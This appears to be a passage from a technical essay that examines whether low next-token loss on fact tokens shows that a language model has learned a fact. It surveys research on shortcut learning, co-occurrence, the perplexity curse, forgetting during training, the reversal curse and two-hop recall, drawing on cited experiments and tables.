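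*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. In its tests, a model had to find a string hidden in a long text. With teacher forcing, it predicted 91.9 per cent of the answer's tokens correctly. When it wrote the answers itself, with the same style of prompt, it got only 45.9 per cent of the answers fully right. (The second figure includes one more task than the first.) These strings were in the prompt, but a stored name or date can also go wrong at its first token. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) found a similar gap after unlearning, when free recall had fallen from 100 to 60 per cent but teacher-forced accuracy was still 96 per cent. Teacher forcing can also inflate the scores of knowledge editing.

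Researchers disagree about what happens after a first mistake. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that errors accumulate, since each one becomes part of the context for the next prediction. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) casts doubt on this, because a model that had to continue from shuffled or even random words still produced text with basic language structure. But a model can recover sentence structure without correcting a factual error, as when a biography starts with the wrong birthplace and continues in grammatical English.

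### Scoring only the fact tokens

Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by measuring loss only on the tokens that state the fact, as Zucchet and colleagues did for their invented biographies. In the 50-token passage, the loss on the birthplace is 0.11 nats for the first model and 4.61 for the second, which clearly distinguishes them. With this measurement, the argument no longer needs premise 1.

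Someone still has to decide which tokens those are. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to annotate 1,000 documents, then trained two smaller models to clean and extend the annotations. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes a method that takes less work and gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. In a passage about physics, "relativity" and "gravity" get more weight than "the" and "and". But a word can be typical of a subject without stating a fact about it, and a date that appears only once may matter more than a name repeated throughout the text.

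Scores based on a few tokens are also noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL sometimes jumped to extremely high values. A single fact often has only two or three tokens. It helps to test the fact in several sentences and to add up the losses on the tokens of a name instead of averaging them. Pooling many facts gives a steadier number, but a good average over a thousand birthplaces still doesn't show which ones the model has wrong.

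Even a reliable low loss on the right token doesn't show where the prediction came from. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models learned how common each birthplace was before they learned where anyone was born. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) suggests this happens because a phrase like "was born in" appears far more often in training than any one name, so a model first learns what usually follows the phrase. If most people in the data come from one city, learning that pattern is enough for a low loss.

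## Ways to predict the right word without having learned the fact

A model can get low loss on a birthplace by learning which city is most common. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a neural network learns a simple pattern that works on its training data instead of the more complex thing its developers wanted it to learn. Next-token training doesn't discourage this, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right token, not on how the model arrived at it. According to premise 2, low loss on a fact token comes from the stored fact, but each shortcut below is another possible explanation.

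### Copying from earlier in the document

A biography might begin "Steve Jobs was born in San Francisco" and later mention "his birthplace, San Francisco". A model can predict the second "San Francisco" by copying the first, even if Jobs never appeared in its training text.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, gave BERT a related passage before each question about a fact. BERT is an early language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The passage helped mainly when it contained the answer. When they blanked out the answer in the passage, BERT still improved if it could work out the missing word from the rest of the passage. So scoring only the first mention of a fact doesn't always test whether a model has learned it, because the model may be able to infer the fact from earlier sentences that don't state it.

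### Guessing from a name or from the question

A model can also complete "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French" because Jean is a French name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT answered "French" for Marais but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

To see how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score, they removed questions from LAMA, a standard set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. They first removed questions where the subject's name contains the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". These made up 12 per cent of all questions and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. Next they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2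 per cent on the full set, 22.3 per cent after the first step and 20.2 per cent after both. BERT may have known some of the facts in the removed questions, but answering them correctly was not good evidence that it did.

A model can sometimes predict the right word without using the subject's name. If it completes every "was born in" with "London", it will often be right. Cao and colleagues built a new set of questions covering the same 41 relations as LAMA, such as birthplace and employer, but made every answer to a relation equally common. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on the new set. Some of this drop could be because the new questions are about more obscure things, but BERT's predictions hardly changed when the answers did. Its five most frequent answers to each relation made up 58 per cent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 per cent on the new set, where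 the five most common true answers covered only 8 per cent of questions. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, so that BERT was given only a blank followed by "was born in", its predictions were often much the same.

For the same reason, choosing a prompt by its score is risky. On questions about where people worked, BERT got 11 per cent right with the prompt "used to work in" and 40 per cent with "was born in". The second prompt is about the wrong fact, but BERT's usual completions of it happened to match the common answers better.

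Larger, newer models than BERT take the same shortcuts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people. They kept a prediction only if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question and they could trace it to a bias, such as the sound of the person's name. They collected more than 8,000 such predictions for each model. The models could not have learned facts about people who do not exist, so a consistent answer across rewordings does not rule out a guess.

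They also checked 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had used to study how models recall facts. The model probably relied on such guesses for 510 of them. Inside the models, processing in the middle layers was important when a model recalled a fact, but the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more when it guessed.

### Words that appear together

Two names co-occur if they appear in the same document or passage. France and Paris co-occur often, so a model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" just by choosing the city that appears most often near "France" in its training data. This method gives a wrong answer when a wrong word co-occurs more often than the right one. Kang and Choi (2023) found in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed "Bell Labs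 is owned by" with "Google" instead of "Nokia". In GPT-J's training data, Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

Kang and Choi also tried answering the questions by counting alone, choosing for each subject the candidate that appeared in the most documents with it. When they limited the candidates to words that correctly answered some question about the same relation, this method got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-J predicted a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did.

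This doesn't prove that GPT-J was just counting co-occurrences. A document that mentions both France and Paris is quite likely to state that Paris is the capital, so a model that learned facts properly would also do best on pairs that co-occur often. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) causally links predictions to properties of the training data. Raw co-occurrence counts can also be poor predictors of accuracy. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) describes pairs that rarely co-occur but that models get right, because the answer appears almost every time the subject does. Models do badly on some frequent pairs in which both names are also common elsewhere. Accuracy in these cases seems to depend on how exclusively the two names appear together, which is still a form of co-occurrence.

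### Reading the answer off the tokens before it

Since teacher forcing gives a model the correct text up to each token, part of an answer can reveal the rest. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, Corsica", a model that has just read "Ajaccio" can predict "Corsica" from knowing where Ajaccio is, without knowing anything about Napoleon.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They show that the cheat can stop a model from learning a task at all. In their task, several paths lead out from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of all the connections and the name of a goal at the end of one path, then has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The task is easy to solve backwards, because only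 one path leads from the goal to the centre.

During training, the model sees the correct path up to each step. Every step after the first is then trivial, because each point has only one onward connection, which the model can look up in the list. Only the first step requires finding which path leads to the goal. Once the model has learned to look up the later steps, they no longer help it learn to plan, and the first step alone is too hard to learn from.

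The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new examples with d paths, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than chance. To confirm the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first step. The models almost always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Even small models learned the task when trained to write the path backwards. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the original failure on graphs of several sizes.

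Average loss would hide most of this failure. With five paths of four steps each, the model would pick the wrong path four times out of five, but its average loss would be only about 0.40 nats.

Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this cheat uses the part of the answer already revealed, while ordinary shortcuts use only the question. More data doesn't help, since the cheat works on every new example. Their task requires planning but no stored facts, so it doesn't show that models fail to learn facts in this way. When testing for factual knowledge, predicting a token correctly counts as evidence only if the text before it hasn't already settled the answer.

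### Invented capitals

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, directly tested whether a model can reach low loss on a fact by learning only that two names go together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for a particular animal, so no model could have seen these facts before. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

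They fine-tuned three models on two versions of the facts. The narrative version states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". In the indirect version, no passage states the fact directly. One passage gives four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and ends "The capital city of Andoria is colored in green". The colours and the other cities are random, so the model has to connect Andoria to Copperton through the colour. The other passages are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

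Zhang and colleagues then calculated two ratios. Write h for the country, r for the relation "capital city", t for the right city and t′ for a random other city:

comparison ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t′ | h, r)

negation ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t | h, not r)

The comparison ratio shows how much more likely the model thinks Copperton is than, say, Northbridge after "The capital city of Andoria is". The negation ratio compares the probability of Copperton after "is" with its probability after "is not". A model that has learned the fact should have a high value for both. A model that has learned only that Andoria and Copperton go together should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, which has a logarithm of 0. These are the logarithms of the ratios:

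| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, narrative text | 13.6 | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| Comparison, indirect text | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Negation, narrative text | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Negation, indirect text | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

If the logarithms are natural, each number is a difference between two losses in nats. After narrative training, Llama 3 8B's loss on the right city was 13.6 nats lower than on a wrong one. But its loss on the right city was only 0.003 nats lower after "is" than after "is not", so it gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "the capital of Andoria is not" as after "the capital of Andoria is".

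The models also answered questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy in per cent, next to what random guessing among the possible answers would give:

| | Narrative text | Indirect text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 25 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 | 5 |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 | 50 |
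| Two-hop question | 38.8 | 92.5 | 5 |

A two-hop question requires combining two facts, as in "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?" The two models performed similarly on the simple questions but differently on every other test. The multiple-choice result means little, because the indirect text contains multiple-choice questions about the capitals. The other two models showed the same pattern.

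Loss would probably have ranked the two versions of Llama 3 8B in the wrong order. After indirect training, the log comparison ratio was 2.1, so the capital was only about eight times as likely as another city. If that held for all 19 other cities, the capital's probability could be at most 0.30, for a loss of about 1.2 nats. The narrative model's loss on the same sentence would have been close to zero, yet it did far worse on the harder questions. Its training loss had already fallen to the entropy of the narrative text, so learning the facts better could not have lowered it further.

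Zhang and colleagues undid the fine-tuning one layer at a time to find out where the models had stored what they learned. After narrative training, the answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, and undoing those changes did not affect performance on the reasoning tasks. After indirect training, performance on both simple questions and reasoning tasks depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. They conclude that a model stores co-occurrence and factual association separately.

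They also applied this finding by training Llama 3 8B on the narrative text, resetting the upper two thirds of its layers, and training it again on the same text. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent. When they instead trained only the lowest third from the start, accuracy rose only to 40.5 per cent. They suggest that the lower layers also learn co-occurrence when trained alone. If so, the layer where a model stores something doesn't show whether it has learned a fact or only a pairing.

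### Whether co-occurrence is a weak form of knowledge

The narrative model must have learned "Copperton" from the training text, because the capital is invented and could not be guessed. It also answered 38.8 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, far above chance, and Zhang and colleagues say that narrative training teaches the factual association weakly. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the model encodes nearly all these facts but does not know many of them.

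A weaker model may have traces of a fact even when it cannot produce it. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models almost never wrote the right answer to some kinds of question, such as who founded a company. But when researchers compared probabilities, the models preferred the right answer to a random wrong one at least half the time in every category. (Half is also what guessing would give, so the weakest results may show no trace at all.)

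The harder tests may also understate what the narrative model learned, because a model can fail a two-hop question when it has learned both facts but cannot combine them. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, a standard transformer trained on both necessary facts answered at most 1.2 per cent of two-hop questions about entities it had not seen in two-hop examples. In a specially designed model, accuracy on such questions rose and then fell during training, while the model could still recall both facts. The indirect text could also have given Zhang and colleagues' models practice in combining statements, which the passage about colours requires.

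The negation ratio is harder to explain as a lack of ability, because the test doesn't require combining facts and the same model handled "is not" much better after indirect training. After narrative training, its prediction of "Copperton" hardly depended on whether the sentence affirmed or denied the fact. The model had learned something about Andoria, but that doesn't amount to knowing its capital. It seems fair to say that the model has weak knowledge, as long as nobody treats its near-zero loss as a measure of how much it knows.

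### Whether small fine-tuning sets exaggerate the problem

Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and co-occurrence is unusually useful in their invented world because each country goes with a single city. A model can therefore predict the city without using the relation. In ordinary text, France appears with Paris, Lyon and Marseille, so co-occurrence alone is not enough to identify the capital. Pretraining also presents common facts in many more than ten wordings.

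The effect was smaller with real facts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with facts recently added to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B answered about 98 per cent of single-fact questions correctly after training on either direct statements or indirect text. On questions that combined facts, training on direct statements raised its accuracy from 27.4 to 61.3 per cent, so the model had learned something it could use. Training on indirect text raised it to 74.6 per cent.

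Pretrained models can also combine some facts without relying on co-occurrence. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on two-hop questions. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because Johansson is American. They therefore removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and every question that a model could guess from only part of its wording. They counted only questions where the model knew both facts separately, and they did not let it write out the intermediate step.

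The best models got more than 80 per cent of the questions right when the link between the two facts was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year. So models can learn more than pairings from pretraining, at least for some kinds of fact. The same study found that 85 per cent of the questions in an earlier test could be answered using shortcuts.

Other work suggests that the problem is a lack of variety in the text rather than fine-tuning itself. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small models from scratch on sequences in which 100 pairs of tokens stood for facts. They placed each pair in one to nine of ten artificial contexts, which differed in their surrounding tokens, the position of the pair, or both. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the contexts where it had seen them. But some models that had seen each fact in very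 few contexts failed in new ones, and further training did not help. More variety slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. These models are tiny and their "facts" are arbitrary pairs, but the results show that low loss in familiar contexts can coexist with failed recall elsewhere, even without fine-tuning.

Models may also move past their early shortcuts with enough training on natural text. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models learn to connect words to descriptions of a scene. Co-occurrence explained their early gains but not their later ones. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that models learn to compare entities in three phases, and that the mix of training data determines which phases appear and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32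 billion parameters, so reliance on simple heuristics also occurs outside toy experiments.

The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for famous facts, which appear in thousands of different sentences in a model's training data, but much less so for obscure facts and for new ones that a developer adds by training on a few similar documents. Low loss on the fact token is least trustworthy under those conditions, which are close to the ones in which Llama 3 learned about Andoria.

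## Text learned by heart that the model cannot use

A model may learn a fact without any shortcut and still be unable to produce it outside the passage it learned it from. This would contradict premise 3, that a model can recall a stored fact and use it in other contexts. Testing the premise requires facts that the model can't guess, evidence that it has learned the text, and questions worded differently from the text. Two sets of experiments, one with invented biographies and one with Wikipedia articles, meet these conditions especially well. In both, models predicted the text almost perfectly but failed most of the questions about it.

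### Biographies that models could recite

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. The sentences give a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city where the employer is based. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later gives her employer as Meta. Each sentence follows one of about 50 patterns. In the basic version, every person has a single biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

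The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, going through them hundreds of times. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models the question format, but the answers about the second half could only come from the biographies.

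By the end of pretraining, the models predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, they answered questions about the first half almost perfectly, but their average accuracy on the second half was 9.7 per cent. Little of that accuracy reflects usable knowledge. They got a third of the birth dates right, for a reason explained below, and always answering "New York" for the employer's city would be right 13.7 per cent of the time. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed on the second half.

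In case fine-tuning had made the models forget the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li also tried adapters, which leave a model's original parameters fixed and train a small number of added ones. Accuracy improved only slightly.

What did help was changing the biographies. The table gives the accuracy on the second half, in per cent, for different versions of the pretraining text:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
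|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five with different wordings, in the same order | 41 |
| Five with different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

Adding questions to the pretraining text also worked. When the models trained on one biography per person together with questions about half of the people, they answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half. A model can therefore learn the same biographies with or without being able to answer questions about them, and we can't tell which from its loss on the biographies.

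### A fact tied to the words before it

In the basic version, the text before the employer, "Meta", always gives the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study, in that order. A model can lower its loss on "Meta" by using any part of this text that identifies the person, not only the name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so on average only about 1.5 people share each one. Adding the birth city gives more than 13 million combinations, enough to single out almost everybody.

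A model could therefore reach near-zero loss by learning that a person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works at Meta. This is true and specific to one person, and the model could only have learned it from that person's biography. But it does not help the model answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", because the question contains a name and no birth date. The models did better on birth dates because the birth date comes straight after the name.

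To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through the pretrained models and trained probes on the last layer to predict each attribute. For the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer did no better than chance when applied just before the birth city, the university or the field of study. Its accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent just before the employer's name. For the model trained on five shuffled and reworded biographies per person, probes for all six attributes were almost perfect before the text had stated any of them.

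They then gave the models only a person's full name. The probes' accuracy closely matched the accuracy of the answers after fine-tuning across the different versions of the pretraining text. A probe could miss an employer that the model retrieves only when a sentence requires it. But fine-tuning on questions should then have enabled the model to name the employer, and it didn't.

A more direct test of the explanation used another version of the biographies. It shuffled the order of three pairs of facts but always kept the birth date before the birth city, the university before the field of study, and the employer before the employer's city. Probes predicted the birth city much better once the model had read the birth date, so the model had partly attached the city to the date instead of the person.

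This also explains why shuffling helps. If the employer sometimes comes first and sometimes last, the name is the only identifying text that always precedes it. A rule based on the birth date fails whenever the date comes later, so training favours the link between name and employer. Rewording similarly weakens rules that depend on exact phrases, although five wordings in a fixed order still leave the earlier facts available as cues. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped.

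Zucchet and colleagues found the same result in their version of the biographies. Random ordering was crucial, and the wording of each person's biographies also had to vary somewhat. Their models trained on shuffled biographies that never repeated exactly, which is another reason to trust their loss measurements.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-style model, which reads text in both directions, but this did not solve the problem. The model answered questions about birth dates and fields of study well but struggled with most other attributes. In "Bellevue, WA", for instance, it can predict the city from the state beside it, so training does little to make it connect the city to the person.

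A model can learn to use a fact it has seen in only one wording if it has seen similar facts in several. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Its accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then did so for the original people too. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but did not have this effect, so the varied text may have to resemble the single biographies.

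### The perplexity curse

The language models people use are not trained from scratch on biographies alone. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested whether a pretrained model does better than one that is. They started with Llama 2, which had already learned from a large and varied body of text, and trained it further on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They tested it with about five questions on each of 256 of these articles and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

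The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on the articles ten times, until its perplexity on them was about 1. With an average that low, the model can have predicted very few tokens badly, so premise 1 holds. Even so, it answered only 27.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues call this the perplexity curse.

The model's accuracy before training was 9.5 per cent, so it had learned something. Its accuracy after training should be compared with the 72.2 per cent it scored when given the article, rather than with 100 per cent, because a strict scoring rule also rejects good answers in slightly different words. Training on the articles closed less than a third of the gap between 9.5 and 72.2 per cent.

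Jiang and colleagues suggest that articles are hard to learn from because they pack many facts together and leave much unsaid. The article on *Oppenheimer* says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's title. A model can predict "Jennifer Lame" there by remembering only the words around the name, but to answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" it has to have connected the name to a title from several sentences earlier. The same problem arose with Anya Forger's employer.

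They tried to solve it by training the model on questions before it read the new articles. These questions were about other films, so they gave away none of the answers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for each order of training:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Old and new articles, then questions on the old | 30.3 | 46.4 |
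| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions on the old articles, then new articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Questions on the old articles, then old articles, then new | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Old articles mixed with their questions, then new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| As in the row above, but starting with questions alone | 48.1 | – |
| None, with the article supplied | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Here "old" means the other films and "new" means the films in the test. Training on questions alone hardly helped the smaller model. The large gain came from training on questions together with the articles that answer them, as in the mixed pretraining of Allen-Zhu and Li. Presumably this taught the model to store information from text in a form it could use to answer questions, though Jiang and colleagues did not examine the model's internals to check.

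Jiang and colleagues ran two further tests that rule out simpler explanations. The first checked whether the model forgets the articles while it learns from the questions, which usually come last. Mixing the new articles into that last stage left accuracy at 30.2 per cent. The second checked whether the facts have too little influence on training because the loss weights every token equally. Halving the weight of every token that wasn't part of an answer made little difference. So the curse isn't just an effect of averaging, and measuring loss only on the fact tokens would not remove it.

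Loss is still relevant despite the curse, because accuracy kept rising as the perplexity on the articles approached 1. But a perplexity of 1 doesn't mean that the model can answer nearly every question.

### Gaining and losing facts during training

The experiments described so far measured knowledge mainly at the end of training. Other researchers tracked individual facts during training and found that models forget facts as well as learn them.

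*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* did this under realistic conditions. The researchers took saved copies of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and resumed pretraining them on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the data with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some in ten different wordings, and some only once.

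Each time a passage appeared, the log-probability of its facts jumped. It then sank again while the model trained on other text. Write R for the share of the total gain that remains. Between step t₁ and step t₂ after the last peak, it changes by

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

For a 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, *a* was about 0.25 for repeated passages, so the model lost about a quarter of what it had gained with each tenfold increase in the number of steps. A model learns a fact this way only if the fact appears again before the previous gain has faded. The researchers suggest that this is why models know so little about obscure subjects, however long they train.

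When the passages varied in wording, the model's log-probabilities rose almost as much on paraphrases as on the original sentences, and it usually forgot more slowly. Repeating identical passages gave larger gains at first, even on the paraphrases, but the two methods had reached similar levels by the end of the experiment. Someone who measured loss on the original sentences soon after training would therefore have overestimated the benefit of repetition.

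Mousavi and colleagues compared loss and recall after each epoch, meaning each full pass through their updated Wikipedia pages. They chose 50 people and 50 places and wrote ten questions about each from its main page. They scored an answer by the share of the expected answer's words that it contained. The table shows perplexity and average recall in per cent for their basic training method:

| Epoch | OLMo 7B: perplexity | Recall | Llama 1B: perplexity | Recall | Llama 8B: perplexity | Recall |
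|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41 | – | 30 | – | 52 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45 | 11.66 | 35 | 7.16 | 52 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41 | 11.06 | 40 | 6.54 | 48 |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39 | 10.73 | 40 | 6.12 | 51 |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38 | 10.49 | 40 | 5.80 | 51 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35 | 10.30 | 40 | 5.56 | 51 |

Perplexity fell throughout training in all three models. OLMo's recall rose for two epochs and then dropped below its starting point, so the copy with the lowest perplexity had the worst recall in the table. A penalty on large changes between epochs raised OLMo's recall to 49 per cent at epoch 2, but it was back to 42 per cent by epoch 10.

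Mousavi and colleagues conclude that loss is a poor guide to learning. Their results for OLMo support this, but those for the two Llama models are less clear. In the smaller Llama, recall rose as perplexity fell and then held steady, while in the larger one recall hardly changed.

They also trained the small Llama for 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages. Perplexity fell quickly and levelled off. Recall peaked at 37 to 38 per cent between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to between 20 and 23 per cent, below its starting level of 30 per cent. The model's accuracy on general multiple-choice tests also fell, from 50 per cent to under 30 within ten epochs. A model that has become worse at answering questions of any kind will do badly on questions about Wikipedia too, whether or not the facts are still in its parameters. The fall in recall therefore shows that low loss on a text does not guarantee correct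 answers about it, but does not show that the model had lost the facts.

All these runs used adapters only on the parts of the model that control which earlier tokens it draws on. According to Zucchet and colleagues, models store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers, which these adapters leave unchanged. The perplexities in the table are far above 1, so the models had not learned these pages by heart. This experiment is therefore evidence about falling loss, and Jiang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about low loss.

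Zucchet and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters and also saw severe forgetting. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the forgetting and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial drop. The patterns of attention between tokens stayed stable, so fine-tuning probably damaged the stored facts rather than the way the model looked them up. Forgetting was milder in the OLMo experiment, probably because most of its training text stayed the same.

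They also found that when a model starts to learn about individuals, it also becomes overconfident about people it has never read about. Before, it spread its probability for such a person's birthplace over the common birthplaces. Now it confidently predicts a wrong one. Its loss on new people is therefore high when fine-tuning starts, and part of the early fall in loss may come from unlearning this overconfidence.

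### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". The loss on the film's title is

−ln q(title | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

Training lowers this number, but the model can only answer "Who directed 'A Journey through Time'?" if it gives the name a high probability given the title. No term in the loss measures that probability, because the name comes before the title in the sentence. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the resulting failure the reversal curse in 2023.

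The reversal curse persists under ordinary next-token training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, many of them stated in both directions so that the models could learn to reverse a statement. They then tested the models on the reversed forms of the remaining facts, which they had left out of training. Models trained in the usual way, including Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, got close to 0 per cent of these right.

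They compared this with two other ways of training. In one, a BERT-style model fills in blanks. In the other, a model like Gemma reads a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out and then predicts the full sentence, so it sometimes has to work out the name from the title. These are the percentages of reversed facts that each got right:

| Facts | Usual training | Predicting from a blanked-out copy | Filling in blanks |
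|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0 | 16.7 | 60.2 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 45.0 | 86.4 |

When training never blanked out the name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0 in every case. The models learned the reverse direction only when training required them to predict in that direction. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a simple probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models store the two directions as separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

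*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments that separate word order from meaning to reject the explanation that models don't understand that "husband of" and "wife of" are inverses. Models that had seen facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in the two directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent by changing only the data they fine-tuned it on. So the reversal curse is not an absolute limit of models that process text from left to right.

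Reversing a sentence gives a fair test only if the reversed question has one right answer and the original fact determines it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, Bobby Paterson is a bassist, but a model asked to name a bassist can correctly name someone else.

The strongest models in the tests by Calderon and colleagues still did somewhat worse on reversed questions, but their accuracy was far above zero. Ordinary text states many well-known facts in both orders, which probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. When a developer adds a fact from a single document, the model doesn't get this exposure to both orders, and the loss on that document doesn't measure whether the model can recall the fact in reverse.

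### Two facts that the model cannot combine

Two-hop questions test another use of stored facts. To name the birthplace of Anna's mother, a model has to recall who the mother is and then where she was born, without writing down the name of the mother, who is the bridge between the two facts.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* studies this in two artificial worlds of 500 entities each. The models train on 5,000 single facts from each world, but they see two-hop sentences, which combine two facts, only from the first. They are then tested on two-hop questions about the second. A standard transformer could almost never answer these, so the researchers built models that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge (the entity that links the two facts) from the first run to the second as if it were a word in the text.

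The most successful design's accuracy on questions that combined facts about the second world, averaged over six runs, peaked at 78 per cent and ended at 49 per cent. Final results ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. At the end, every run still answered all single-fact questions about that world correctly, and the model usually found the right bridge. When the researchers inserted the correct bridge, accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points. The model could recall the mother's birthplace when the text named her, but often could not when it had worked out for itself who she was.

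The decline came from learning to predict the rest of the text. When the same model trained only on the answers, it ended at 99 per cent. In full next-token training, a model can lower its loss by remembering which questions happened to appear in the training text. The researchers calculated that such a model's training loss would be 2.03 nats lower per two-hop sentence than that of a model that knew all the relevant facts but treated every entity alike.

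Removing this incentive raised the peak to 93 per cent but didn't stop the later decline. The decline stopped when the researchers also removed the requirement to predict the other words in two-hop sentences. They do not know why predicting those words causes the decline.

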